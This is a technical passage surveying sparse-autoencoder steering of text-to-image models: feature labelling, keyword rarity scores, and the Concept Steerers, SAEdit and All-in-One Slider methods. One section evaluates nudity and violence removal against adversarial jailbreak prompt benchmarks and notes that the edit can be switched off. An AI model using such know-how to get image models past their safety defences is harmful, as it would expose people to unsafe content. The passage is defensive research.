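The edit in step 3 uses one feature at a time. It pushes the prompt's embedding towards the feature and the negative embedding away from it. Write e_j for the prompt's vector at token j, n_j for the negative embedding's vector at the same position, and w_f for the feature's decoder direction. With equal strength on both sides, the edit is

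e′_j = e_j + λ w_f

n′_j = n_j − λ w_f

The feature does not have to be active in the prompt beforehand, so the edit can add sunglasses to a prompt that never mentions them.

The opposite signs matter because guidance amplifies the difference between the run with the prompt and the run without it. Opposite shifts widen that difference, while an identical shift in both runs leaves it unchanged. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) steered SDXL with features from its denoiser and found that when a feature was added in both runs, the two effects inhibited each other. A label from this pipeline therefore describes what a feature does under strong steering. Someone who reuses the same λ but edits only the prompt's embedding gets roughly half the shift, and may not see the attribute at all.

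### Choosing one keyword

Inverse document frequency comes from text search, where it gives more weight to words that few documents contain. In this pipeline, each feature's list of keywords takes the place of a document. Olson and colleagues do not give their formula, but the usual one is

idf(k) = ln(N / n_k)

where N is the number of features and n_k is the number of features for which the vision-language model returned keyword k.

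For example, suppose there are 1,000 features, and Qwen2.5-VL returns "colourful" for 400 of them and "elderly" for only 5. "Colourful" then scores ln(1000/400) ≈ 0.92, and "elderly" scores ln(1000/5) ≈ 5.3. A feature with both keywords on its list gets the label "elderly".

Ranking labels by rarity is usually the better choice because it filters out effects that many steering directions share, without anyone having to list them. For example, a strong push in almost any direction may shift colours and contrast, so "colourful" may describe steering in general rather than the particular feature.

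The same rule can also give a high score to a keyword that appears by chance. If one of the four steered pictures happens to contain an umbrella, and no other feature gets that keyword, "umbrella" scores ln 1000 = 6.9 and beats "elderly", even if all four pictures show old people. Any keyword that comes up for just one feature gets this maximum score.

A simple remedy is to ask for keywords separately for each pair of pictures, one original and one steered, and to multiply the rarity score by the number of pairs in which the keyword appears. Text search does the same when it multiplies inverse document frequency by term frequency. With the invented numbers, this puts "elderly" well ahead:

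| Keyword | Features that got it (of 1,000) | Rarity score | Pairs that show it (of 4) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 400 | 0.92 | 4 | 3.7 |
| elderly | 5 | 5.3 | 4 | 21.2 |
| umbrella | 1 | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 |

Synonyms cause a related problem. If the model writes "elderly" for two features and "old man", "aged" and "senior citizen" for one each, the last three all score 6.9. An unusual phrase can outscore a common one just because it is rare, which may be how "creative expression" became a label. Merging synonyms before counting would help. Requiring a minimum count would too, but it would also remove correct labels for attributes that only one feature controls.

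### What the other steps can miss

The filter in step 2 discards about nine features in ten before anyone has looked at their effects. For an SAE with 24,576 features and four steered pictures each, this reduces the number of pictures to generate from 98,000 to about 10,000. But MS-COCO captions describe ordinary scenes in plain language, so a feature for film noir or watercolour may never activate on them. The filter also omits verbs, such as "smiling" in "a woman smiling at the camera", although a smile is the kind of attribute that people want to control. And a feature that describes the whole prompt may activate mainly on CLIP's end-of-sentence token, which is not a word. Using actual image prompts in step 1, and keeping verbs and the final token, would remove some of these gaps with little extra work.

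With only four pictures, an object can easily appear by chance. Suppose that 10% of all pictures contain a dog, whatever the feature does, and that steering redraws each scene independently. The chance that a dog appears in at least one of four steered pictures and in none of the four originals is (1 − 0.9⁴) × 0.9⁴, or about 23%. Reusing the starting noise should lower this figure, but many other objects could also appear by chance. The choice of prompts also limits which features can be labelled. A feature that ages people has nothing to act on in four landscapes, and the anime feature in Flux would have received that label only if one of the prompts had asked for a cartoon.

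A single keyword also leaves out side effects. For example, the label "blonde hair" would be incomplete if the feature also makes people younger. Keeping the whole ranked list of keywords takes no extra work and would show at least some of these side effects.

The vision-language model can only report differences that it can detect and describe, and its training can affect the wording, as Gemini's label "Harmful stereotypes" shows. Some of Qwen2.5-VL's labels, such as "spiritual symbolism", are too vague to predict a picture. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing SAE features, includes a rubric that would identify such labels. A language model scores each description from 1 to 5, giving a 2 to a vague umbrella label and a 1 to a list of unrelated items.

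Labels also depend on the strength of the edit. The keywords describe noise if λ is too small to change the pictures much, and damage if it is large enough to break them down. The same λ can be mild for a feature with normally high activations and extreme for one with normally low activations, so Daujotas scaled each edit to the feature's maximum activation. A further safeguard would be to generate pictures at two or three strengths and keep only the keywords that appear at more than one of them.

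### Detecting a concept and producing it

The filter in step 2 assumes that a feature that responds to descriptive words will also change what the picture shows. Work on language models gives reason to doubt this. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the text it writes.

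They give each feature a score for both roles. First they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that the language model uses to turn vectors into words, and list the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature which are also on this list. For the output score, they raise the feature strongly while the model continues the phrase "In my experience,". They then compute

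P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it.

One feature in layer 8 of their model activates on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it does nothing useful at moderate strengths, and at high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but too high a strength produces only "hair hair hair".

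Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in all, on how well they detect patterns in the input and how strongly they affect the output. Few features scored high on both. Those in the first half of the layers mostly detected input patterns, those in the last third mostly affected the output, and those in between scored low on both. Removing the roughly 60% of features with an output score below 0.01 clearly improved the average steering result.

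Selecting features by their effect helps, but by less than the two- to threefold overall gain they report. That figure compares their filtered features with results that the benchmark's creators had published earlier, and their own unfiltered features already did better than those results. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times as high). Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

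Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why activations are a poor guide to the effects of steering. From ordinary prompts, we can learn how a model responds only to the combinations of activations that occur in those prompts. Steering along a decoder direction usually creates a combination that none of them contains, so two models could behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond to the edit in opposite ways. The gradient of the output does contain this information, and computing it takes a single backward pass through the model. When Guo and colleagues switched off single features in four language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit to the activations.

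In one of their examples, Gemma 2 gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that an activation-based method ranked first had almost no effect, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403.

None of these experiments used the text encoder of an image model. In an image model, a denoiser uses the encoder's output to produce a picture, so the pattern across layers may differ, but the underlying problem is the same. Olson and colleagues directly test what features produce in steps 3 and 4, which makes their labels more useful for steering than labels based on activating words. However, their filter still selects features by detection, so it could remove some of the best ones for steering. Increasing the activations of a random sample of the discarded features would show how many have a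 clear effect.

### Scores for labels

Most automatic scores for labels measure detection. In the usual procedure, one language model writes a label from examples, and another uses the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

The score is at least repeatable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same language-model SAE and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin could not check the score against known features, because the synthetic data with known features contain no text for a label to describe.

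Tests against random baselines are less encouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose own weights were random, and their scores were also surprisingly close to those for a trained model. A label can therefore fit its feature and score highly even if the feature captures nothing the model has learned.

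Similar problems arise with vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures of interpretability on SAEs for CLIP, using images in which people had marked the concepts. On one existing measure, an untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones. Only the paper's own matching-based scores and one called TAPAScore clearly separated trained SAEs from both untrained ones and random activations.

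Good detection scores are also weak evidence of good steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by label score and by steering performance. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest influence on the model's next word, the correlation fell to about zero.

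Scoring labels by the feature's effect on the output is more relevant here, and *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that would suit images. A language model is steered once with the labelled feature and once with each of two random ones, and a judge model is given the label and the three sets of output. The label passes if the judge picks the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing. The strength of each edit is adjusted so that all three features change the model's predictions by the same amount, which prevents the judge from just picking the most distorted set. For one group of SAE features in Gemma 2, labels based on the texts that activate a feature passed 49% of the time, and labels based on the words it promotes passed about 55–56% of the time. With an image model,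 the judge would compare three sets of steered pictures.

Such a test also needs a baseline. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses two when it scores labels by intervention. It shuffles the labels among the features, and it repeats the test with an SAE whose directions are random. Nobody could describe the effects of the random directions, even in late layers. For images, the second baseline would mean steering with random directions of the same length and checking that the vision-language model does not find equally convincing keywords for them.

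### Using both kinds of evidence

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared the two kinds of label on the image encoders of two vision-language models. For effect-based labels, they fed in a blank white picture, raised one feature and prompted the model to describe the picture. For input-based labels, they gave the model the five pictures that activated the feature most. They also tested a combined method, which used those five pictures while raising the feature.

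A label's score is how often pictures of it, generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, activated the feature more than random photographs did. Guessing would give 0.5. In Gemma 3, effect-based labels scored 0.675, input-based labels up to 0.791 and combined labels up to 0.838. The test measures what activates a feature, which favours input-based labels, so the gain from adding the intervention is more informative than the lead of input-based labels over effect-based ones.

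Input-based labels also had a weakness, which Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias. If a feature responds to branches, and most photographs of branches also contain a bird, the label may come out as "bird". They examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in one score. For the encoder of InternVL3, 125 of these got a label about the background from steering but a label about an animal from the top pictures. When they hid the parts of each picture where the feature was inactive, the number fell to 19. These counts measure the bias accurately only if the steering labels are correct. The 300 features are also extreme cases, so the bias must be rarer among features in general.

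They also found that input-based labels scored better when they were close in meaning to the feature's effect-based label. This suggests a check for the SAE of a text encoder that takes little extra computation. A language model can label a feature from the words that activate it, using activations already recorded in step 1 of the pipeline, and a sentence-similarity model can compare that label with the keyword from the images. If the two agree, a keyword such as "umbrella" is unlikely to be accidental.

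A label based on what activates a feature and a label based on the feature's effect can disagree and both be correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on sentences about business competition and, when raised, makes a language model write about war. A reader needs both labels to guess that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When the labels differ in this way, the effect-based label should take priority for steering, with the activating words stored beside it.

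*D-Scope* finds features in the denoiser without written labels. It compares a typed query with the image patches that activate each feature, but it then has to test separately whether the feature it finds can steer the image.

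## Steering with a concept typed in words

Steering does not have to start from a labelled feature. In Concept Steerers, the method of Kim and Ghadiyaram, a user who wants a snowier picture types "winter". The text encoder turns this phrase, C, into vectors x_C, and the SAE turns those into activations, ENC(x_C). The method multiplies all the activations by a strength λ, decodes them and adds the result to the prompt's embedding x:

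x′ = x + W_dec(λ ENC(x_C))

For example, if the prompt vector is x = (2, 1) and the phrase activates a single feature with strength 2 and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), decoding gives 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). With λ = 0.5, the method adds half of this to the prompt vector, giving (2.6, 1.8). With λ = −0.5, it subtracts half, giving (1.4, 0.2). A real phrase activates many features, and the method doesn't require knowing what any of them represents.

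The method computes the edit without using the prompt, so with a negative λ it subtracts the same amount from a prompt full of winter words as from one about a beach. This makes the method simple to run, but any damage from removing a concept also affects harmless prompts.

The edit also applies to the whole prompt rather than to a chosen word, because x and x_C each contain one vector per position and the formula adds them position by position. If the prompt is "A car" and the phrase is "A blue car", the change computed from "blue" is added to "car", because both words come second. The padding changes too, because in CLIP the padding after "nudity" also carries some of that meaning. An edit this broad is better suited to applying a style or blocking nudity than to changing one person's hair.

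### What the sparse step contributes

The decoder normally adds an offset, b_pre, which the edit leaves out. The full reconstruction of the phrase is x̂_C = W_dec ENC(x_C) + b_pre, and λ can move outside the matrix multiplication, so

x′ = x + λ(x̂_C − b_pre)

An SAE that rebuilt the phrase perfectly would have x̂_C = x_C. The edit would then be λ(x_C − b_pre), which is the phrase's own embedding minus a constant, and anyone could compute it without sparse features. Training pushes the SAE towards this result, since it rewards accurate reconstruction. Writing e_C = x_C − x̂_C for the reconstruction error gives

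x′ = x + λ(x_C − b_pre − e_C)

Apart from the constant, any advantage over adding the raw embedding must therefore come from omitting the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This could help if that part is mostly irrelevant to the concept.

The error during steering may differ greatly from the error in training, because Kim and Ghadiyaram switch off TopK when they steer. With TopK, the three-feature SAE from the first section rebuilt (3, 4) exactly from one feature. Without TopK, all three features contribute, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8), which is twice as long. Setting λ = 0.5 would then add the whole phrase instead of half of it.

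The main text of the paper has no comparison with adding the raw embedding, but an appendix tries three simpler edits:

- λx_C
- λ(x_C − b_pre)
- λ(x_C − e_C)

In Kim and Ghadiyaram's example images for adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a model's defences, all three edits left some unsafe content or damaged the picture. They conclude that the SAE's non-linearity is essential and that no linear approximation can replace it. However, the second edit differs from the full method only by λe_C, and without TopK that term may mainly change the edit's length. The comparison includes no success rates and does not show whether a different λ would have made the simpler edits work.

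All-in-One Slider (Ye et al.) applies the same formula to faces. It compares the SAE edit with λx_C on three attributes, using the rating and identity score from its layer comparison.

| Attribute | Rating: raw embedding | Rating: SAE | Identity: raw embedding | Identity: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.791 | 4.049 | 0.497 | 0.716 |
| Smile | 4.220 | 4.265 | 0.520 | 0.637 |
| Makeup | 3.960 | 4.291 | 0.489 | 0.742 |
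| Average | 3.990 | 4.202 | 0.502 | 0.698 |

The SAE edit scores better in every comparison, and the gap in identity preservation is large. Part of that gap may come from the strength of the edit rather than its direction. The raw vector may be longer, and Ye and colleagues find that a larger λ preserves identity less well. The raw vector also keeps the constant that the SAE version drops. A fairer comparison would subtract an average embedding from the raw vector and tune λ separately for each method.

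Subtracting the embedding of a second phrase also removes what all embeddings share. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) does this without an SAE. A language model writes pairs of prompts such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". The method averages the vectors of the words that differ, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length one. The pairs must be balanced. When the young examples were women and the old ones men, steering along the age direction also changed gender. Ekin and Gandelsman report results comparable to those of methods that need training. The difference between two phrases is therefore a stronger alternative to the SAE than the raw embedding of one phrase.

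The clearest case for sparse features comes from language models. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, uses an SAE to clean up directions found by contrasting texts with and without a concept. Amplifying the features that best separated the two sets of texts raised steering success by 4–16%. Concept Steerers instead keeps every feature that the phrase activates, including those for other things associated with the phrase.

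*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that an SAE may not have learned the concept a user wants. This limits steering with labelled features, but a typed phrase still produces an edit by combining the features the SAE has.

### Adding a change or replacing the embedding

Concept Steerers adds a change to the original embedding, as Olson and colleagues do, while Kamenetsky and colleagues replace a token's vector with the decoder's output. If z_C stands for the change in activations, the replacement is

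x′ = W_dec(ENC(x) + λz_C) + b_pre = x̂ + λW_dec z_C

Adding the same change to the original x would give x + λW_dec z_C. At every strength, replacement differs from addition by x̂ − x, the negative of the prompt's reconstruction error. For example, if an SAE reconstructs (2, 1) as (1.8, 1.3), then with the numbers used earlier and λ = 0.5, replacement gives (2.4, 2.1) and addition gives (2.6, 1.8). Even at λ = 0, replacement gives (1.8, 1.3) instead of the original (2, 1).

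Replacement has an advantage over addition for removing a concept. The SAE measures how much of the concept is in the prompt, so setting the feature's activation to zero removes exactly what the SAE detected. Addition can remove too much, because it subtracts a fixed amount. If the edit subtracts 1, a feature with an activation of 0.4 ends up 0.6 below zero, and a feature that was absent from the prompt ends up 1 below zero.

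A method can have both advantages if it encodes the prompt, sets the unwanted activations to zero and subtracts only the decoded difference from the original embedding. Daujotas made the same correction by adding the reconstruction error back. However, this method works only for features that the SAE detects in the prompt, and an adversarial prompt may produce nudity without activating the expected features. A fixed subtraction doesn't depend on detection, which may be one reason it works well against such prompts.

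### Removing nudity and violence

Kim and Ghadiyaram's main test was removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, using the concept phrase "nudity" and a negative λ. An automatic detector flags the images that count towards the attack success rate, so the rate depends on the detector and its threshold. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts detected body parts, including feet and armpits, and reports 582 for the same model on I2P. That count cannot be compared with an attack success rate, which is a share of prompts.

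The table gives the attack success rates. All the prompt sets except I2P are adversarial.

| Prompt set | Prompts | No steering | Concept Steerers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, nudity | 4,703 | 17.8% | 0.36% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity (three sets) | 285 | 88.10% | 7.02% |
| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 1,000 | 95.70% | 6.00% |
| P4D, nudity | 151 | 98.70% | 1.99% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, nudity | 142 | 69.70% | 2.11% |
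| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 750 | 99.6% | 43.7% |

On I2P, steering cut the number of nude images from about 837 to 17. An ordinary negative prompt cut it to about 35 (0.74%), so most of the benefit on everyday prompts did not require an SAE. The adversarial sets are stronger evidence because the SAE was trained on the I2P prompts but not on the adversarial ones. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, the negative prompt still let through about 31%, compared with 7% for Concept Steerers.

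Concept Steerers reports an average rate of 87.05% without steering and 4.28% with steering across the four adversarial nudity benchmarks. (The four unsteered rates in the table average 88.05%, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.) TraSCE, which steers away from a concept using gradients computed during generation, has a reported average of 5.51%. It did better than Concept Steerers on Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk and worse on MMA-Diffusion and P4D.

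Comparisons with several other methods are less reliable because the paper's table seems to contain a copying error. Seven methods have the same figure for UnlearnDiffAtk as for I2P. One of them, ESD, has 2.87% in both columns, but that figure is impossible with UnlearnDiffAtk's 142 prompts because four images would be 2.82% and five would be 3.52%. ESD's figure for P4D, 15.49%, is possible with 142 prompts but not with P4D's 151, so the results have probably shifted by one column.

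This affects the paper's headline claim of a 20.01% improvement, which is the gap in percentage points between Concept Steerers and SAFREE's printed average of 24.29%. SAFREE, which filters harmful tokens out of the prompt, is one of the seven. MACE, which retrains the image model, is another, and its printed average of 1.94% would beat Concept Steerers. The sharp fall from the unsteered model does not depend on any of these figures.

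Violence proved much harder to remove. With Concept Steerers, more than two in five of the violence prompts still produced violent images, compared with 94.8% with the negative prompt. SLD-Max, an earlier method that guides generation away from unsafe content, had a rate of 40.4%. However, its image quality was much worse, with an FID of 28.75 on ordinary captions, compared with 18.67 for Concept Steerers. Violence may be harder to remove because it can take many forms, such as blood, weapons or an attack, and the edit from one typed word may not cover them all.

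Jiang and colleagues object that such methods only break the link between a text and a concept. The denoiser can still draw nudity, so an adversarial prompt may still produce it, and anyone who has the model's files can switch the edit off. The low rates in the table are only a partial answer to this objection. The P4D prompts, for example, were aimed at two other defences. None of these results shows how Concept Steerers would perform against prompts designed to defeat it.

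### Strength, quality and speed

On I2P, the attack success rate fell steadily as λ became more negative:

| λ | Attack success rate | Images out of 4,703 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8% | 837 |
| −0.1 | 2.59% | 122 |
| −0.2 | 1.23% | 58 |
| −0.3 | 0.87% | 41 |
| −0.4 | 0.60% | 28 |
| −0.5 | 0.36% | 17 |

The weakest edit removed about 85% of the nude images. The attack success rate was still falling at a strength of −0.5, so the table doesn't show where stronger edits stop helping. Very strong edits can also change objects or damage the picture, so the setting with the lowest attack success rate isn't necessarily the best.

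These values of λ do not carry over to other software. A re-implementation of Kim and Ghadiyaram's method in the eval-learn package reverses the sign, so that a positive multiplier removes the concept. The multiplier starts at 1, with 5 or 10 suggested if too much of the concept still gets through. The paper's formula changes only the prompt's embedding, but the package also changes the negative embedding in the opposite direction, which nearly doubles the effect at its default guidance scale of 7.5.

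Kim and Ghadiyaram tested how nudity removal affects harmless prompts by leaving it on while generating images from everyday MS-COCO captions. FID rose from 16.71 to 18.67 and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8, so steering makes images slightly worse on both measures even when there is nothing to remove. The negative prompt had a slightly better FID, 18.33, but a lower CLIP score, 30.1.

People did not notice a drop in quality. Kim and Ghadiyaram showed 22 participants 50 safe images from the original model alongside the steered versions, and asked them to choose by visual quality alone. Participants preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9% of the time. They were not asked whether the image still matched its prompt, so they could still prefer one that had lost a requested object.

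Concept Steerers adds little computation because it only encodes one short phrase and adds a vector, leaving the number of denoising steps unchanged. On one data-centre graphics card, an image took 3.16 seconds with Concept Steerers and 3.02 without it, compared with 4.24 for SAFREE and 15.62 for TraSCE.

### Styles, composition and Flux

The same formula adds a concept when λ is positive. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the styles "HDR", "black and white", "sepia tone" and "astrophotography" gradually came to dominate a landscape as λ rose towards 0.5. A negative λ can also push the image towards the concept's opposite. With "minimalist", the picture became simpler as λ approached 1 and more crowded as it approached −1. With "zoom-in, magnify", a negative λ zoomed out but also blurred the image.

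In SDXL-Turbo, steering with "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog's face into a picture of the whole dog, and "a blue car" turned a car blue. "Winter" added snow to a tree and also removed its leaves. Whether losing the leaves is a side effect depends on what the user meant by "winter", which the word alone doesn't specify.

Kim and Ghadiyaram also removed nudity from some Flux images, which shows that the approach can work with a transformer denoiser. However, the only evidence for Flux, styles and composition is selected example images, so there is no success rate comparable to the one for nudity.

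### One slider for many facial attributes

All-in-One Slider, by Ye and colleagues, applies the same formula to faces in SDXL. It trains one SAE, and the user then types the attribute. Other methods usually train a separate slider for each attribute. Concept Sliders trains a small set of additional denoiser weights for "smile", another for "old", and so on, while AttributeControl learns a separate direction in the text embedding for each one.

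The rating in the tests is the average of three scores out of 5 from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, for how well the edit matches the request, whether the person is still recognizable, and whether the picture looks natural. This average can be fairly high even when the edit fails. An unchanged image could score 1 for the edit and 5 for each of the others, which averages 3.67. The face-recognition score has the same weakness, because an unchanged image preserves identity best.

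| Edit | Concept Sliders: rating / identity | AttributeControl: rating / identity | All-in-One Slider: rating / identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.794 / 0.434 | 4.039 / 0.601 | 4.049 / 0.716 |
| Smile | 4.144 / 0.496 | 4.395 / 0.695 | 4.265 / 0.637 |
| Makeup | 4.542 / 0.653 | 4.268 / 0.604 | 4.291 / 0.742 |
| Old and smile | 4.150 / 0.499 | 3.667 / 0.376 | 4.212 / 0.688 |
| Old and makeup | 3.801 / 0.522 | 4.056 / 0.635 | 4.428 / 0.628 |
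| Smile and makeup | 4.059 / 0.479 | 4.248 / 0.515 | 4.297 / 0.635 |

For single attributes, All-in-One Slider performs about as well as the dedicated sliders. AttributeControl has a slightly higher average rating (4.23 versus 4.20), while All-in-One Slider preserves identity better on average. This is a good result for a method that needs no training for each new attribute, although "old", "smile" and "makeup" were all in the SAE's training texts.

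The advantage is clearer when two attributes change at once. All-in-One Slider has the highest rating for all three pairs and the highest identity score for two. Because decoding is linear, two edits can simply be added:

x′ = x + λ₁W_dec ENC(x_A) + λ₂W_dec ENC(x_B)

Adding vectors doesn't guarantee that the denoiser will render both attributes well, and AttributeControl's low scores for "old and smile" show that a combination can fail. All-in-One Slider's average rating is higher for pairs (4.31) than for single attributes (4.20), which is odd if pairs are harder. The rating model may be scoring the two kinds of request differently, so small gaps in the table deserve little weight.

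The usable range of strengths was narrow. At λ = 0.15 the edits were often too weak, and at 0.30 the attribute was clear but the person was harder to recognize, especially for "old". Some loss of likeness is unavoidable there, because ageing changes the features that identify a face. Ye and colleagues also tracked facial landmarks as λ rose. The movement was nearly linear for all three methods, with R² values of 0.973 for All-in-One Slider, 0.966 for Concept Sliders and 0.962 for AttributeControl.

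The algebra also fits the edits that made people look more like Einstein or Barack Obama, whose names were not in the training texts. If the SAE reconstructs the vectors for a name reasonably well, the edit is close to adding the name's embedding. The evidence is again example images, with no comparison to adding that embedding directly.

Other examples are edits of real photographs, which first require finding starting noise that reproduces the photo. One edit added a smile without distorting the face.

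The basic formula has no term that picks out one person in a picture of two. To do this, Ye and colleagues added a module that gathers the attribute's features onto a single word, such as "woman". They fine-tuned it together with the SAE on 4,000 pairs of sentences, one with an attribute and one without. In their examples, the man aged while the woman beside him stayed the same. This version is less simple than the basic method because it needs paired sentences and a second round of training that involves the image model.

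## Changing one attribute of one subject by degrees

Concept Steerers changes every position in the prompt, whereas SAEdit, the method of Kamenetsky and colleagues, changes the vector of a single word. Given "a woman and a boy on a beach", it aims to make the woman laugh, slightly or heartily, without changing the boy. It finds the direction for "laughing" by comparing pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute.

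### From prompt pairs to a direction

For the pair "a woman" (the source) and "a woman laughing" (the target), the steps are:

1. Run both prompts through T5 and encode every token's vector with the SAE.
2. For each prompt, record each feature's highest activation on any token. T5 may put the information about laughing on more than one token, and the maximum finds it wherever it is.
3. Divide the target's activations by the source's, adding a small constant ε to the source to avoid dividing by zero.
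4. Divide all the ratios by the largest one, and keep the features that exceed a threshold ρ between 0 and 1.
5. Build a direction d that has the target's activations for those features and zero for all the others.

With s_i and t_i for feature i's highest activation in the source and target, the ratio is

R_i = t_i / (s_i + ε)

Suppose there are only three features, with activations (2.0, 0, 1.0) in the source and (2.1, 1.5, 0.9) in the target, and ε = 0.1. The ratios are 2.1/2.1 = 1.0, 1.5/0.1 = 15 and 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. Dividing by 15 gives 0.07, 1 and 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the second feature, and d = (0, 1.5, 0).

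The ratio strongly favours features that are absent from the source. With the same ε, a feature that rises from 0 to 0.5 scores 5, while one that rises from 1.0 to 4.0 scores 3.6. The method can therefore miss an attribute that T5 represents by strengthening a feature that is already active. It also ignores features that fall, so a direction for "old" adds features linked to age but doesn't subtract those linked to youth.

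The direction from one pair may also reflect accidents of its wording. SAEdit therefore repeats the procedure on 100 pairs written by GPT-5, such as "man eating cake" and "happy man eating cake". It stacks the 100 directions d_i as the rows of a matrix and takes the leading singular vector, which is the unit vector v that maximizes Σ(d_i · v)². For example, three pairs might give (1.5, 0), (1.4, 0) and (1.6, 0.9), where the first number is a laughing feature and the second is a party feature that one pair happened to activate. The leading singular vector is then (0.97, 0.22), which is mostly laughing.

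On their project page, Kamenetsky and colleagues call this last step PCA (principal component analysis), which normally subtracts the average direction first. In the example, subtracting it would give (0.17, 0.99), or almost pure "party", because it would remove the laughing that the pairs have in common. Anyone reimplementing the method should leave the average in.

Kamenetsky and colleagues found that adding or dropping a few features by hand sometimes makes an edit cleaner. Labels would help a user see which of the selected features are unrelated to laughing.

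*Sparse Relaxed-Lasso Steering*, a 2026 method, replaces this kind of hand-made selection rule with an optimization. It uses the Lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with few non-zero numbers. If Δ is the desired change in the embedding and a is the change in activations, the usual Lasso objective is

‖Δ − W_dec a‖² + μ‖a‖₁

The penalized regression can select a feature whose activation rises from 1.0 to 4.0 and, in its usual form, one whose activation falls. The penalty makes the estimated changes too small, so a second regression re-estimates them using only the selected features. The method also sets the steering strength automatically by trying a fixed number of values. In the reported results, it balances achieving the attribute, preserving the rest of the picture and keeping it sharp better than competing methods do.

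### Editing one word

SAEdit applies the direction by replacing the chosen word's vector x with

x′ = x̂ + λW_dec d

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The edit moves the word along a straight line in T5's space, and the vector W_dec d needs computing only once for each attribute.

When the slider is at λ = 0, this gives x̂ instead of x, so the picture may already differ from the original. The supplement to *All in One Slider* (Ye et al., 2026) describes a method for editing one subject among several that avoids this by adding the decoded change to the subject's original vector.

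All the other words keep their vectors and positions, whereas typing "laughing" into the prompt would change them. SAEdit can also edit two people separately. In one set of examples, a woman laughs more in each image from left to right, and the man beside her gets older from top to bottom. Another set adds a smile and glasses to the same person in varying amounts.

Ekin and Gandelsman tested how the choice of tokens to steer affects an edit, using their own directions in Flux. They scored the strength of each edit with a vision-language model and measured the change to the picture with DreamSim, an image distance trained to match human judgements of similarity. Steering only the first token gave an edit score of 0.15 and a distance of 0.06. Steering the relevant words, chosen by a language model, gave 0.38 and 0.20. Steering every token raised the edit score slightly, to 0.44, but increased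 the distance far more, to 0.34.

### When to apply the edit

A denoiser forms large shapes before fine details. In the early steps the array is almost all noise, which hides small details more than large shapes, so these steps determine where the head, shoulders and horizon go. Wrinkles and strands of hair appear later. An edit applied from the first step can therefore move the head, while one applied late mostly changes details within the existing layout.

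SAEdit therefore increases the strength as generation proceeds. The user sets a slider value ω, and the strength λ at step t is

ω_t = min(e^(tω) − 1, τ)

with an upper limit of τ = 15ω. If t counts steps and ω = 0.1, the strength is 0 at the start, 0.35 at step 3 and 0.82 at step 6, and it stays at 1.5 from step 10. With ω = 0.2, it reaches its limit of 3.0 at step 7.

The formula only works for positive ω. At ω = −0.1 the limit is −1.5, which is lower than anything the exponential part produces, so the full edit would apply from the first step. To remove an attribute gradually, one can compute the schedule for ω = 0.1 and negate it.

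Kamenetsky and colleagues prefer this curve to a linear increase because it starts more gently, but they don't test a linear one. Whether it does start more gently depends on the units of t. If t counts steps, the strength reaches its limit by step 15 at the latest, which is faster than a linear increase over a 30-step run. If t instead runs from 0 to 1 and ω = 3, the strength is 3.5 halfway and 19 at the end, so the start is gentler.

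Ekin and Gandelsman increase the strength linearly for local edits such as a smile. For changes to the whole scene, such as winter or a crowd, they apply full strength from the beginning because the layout has to change.

### Results on portraits

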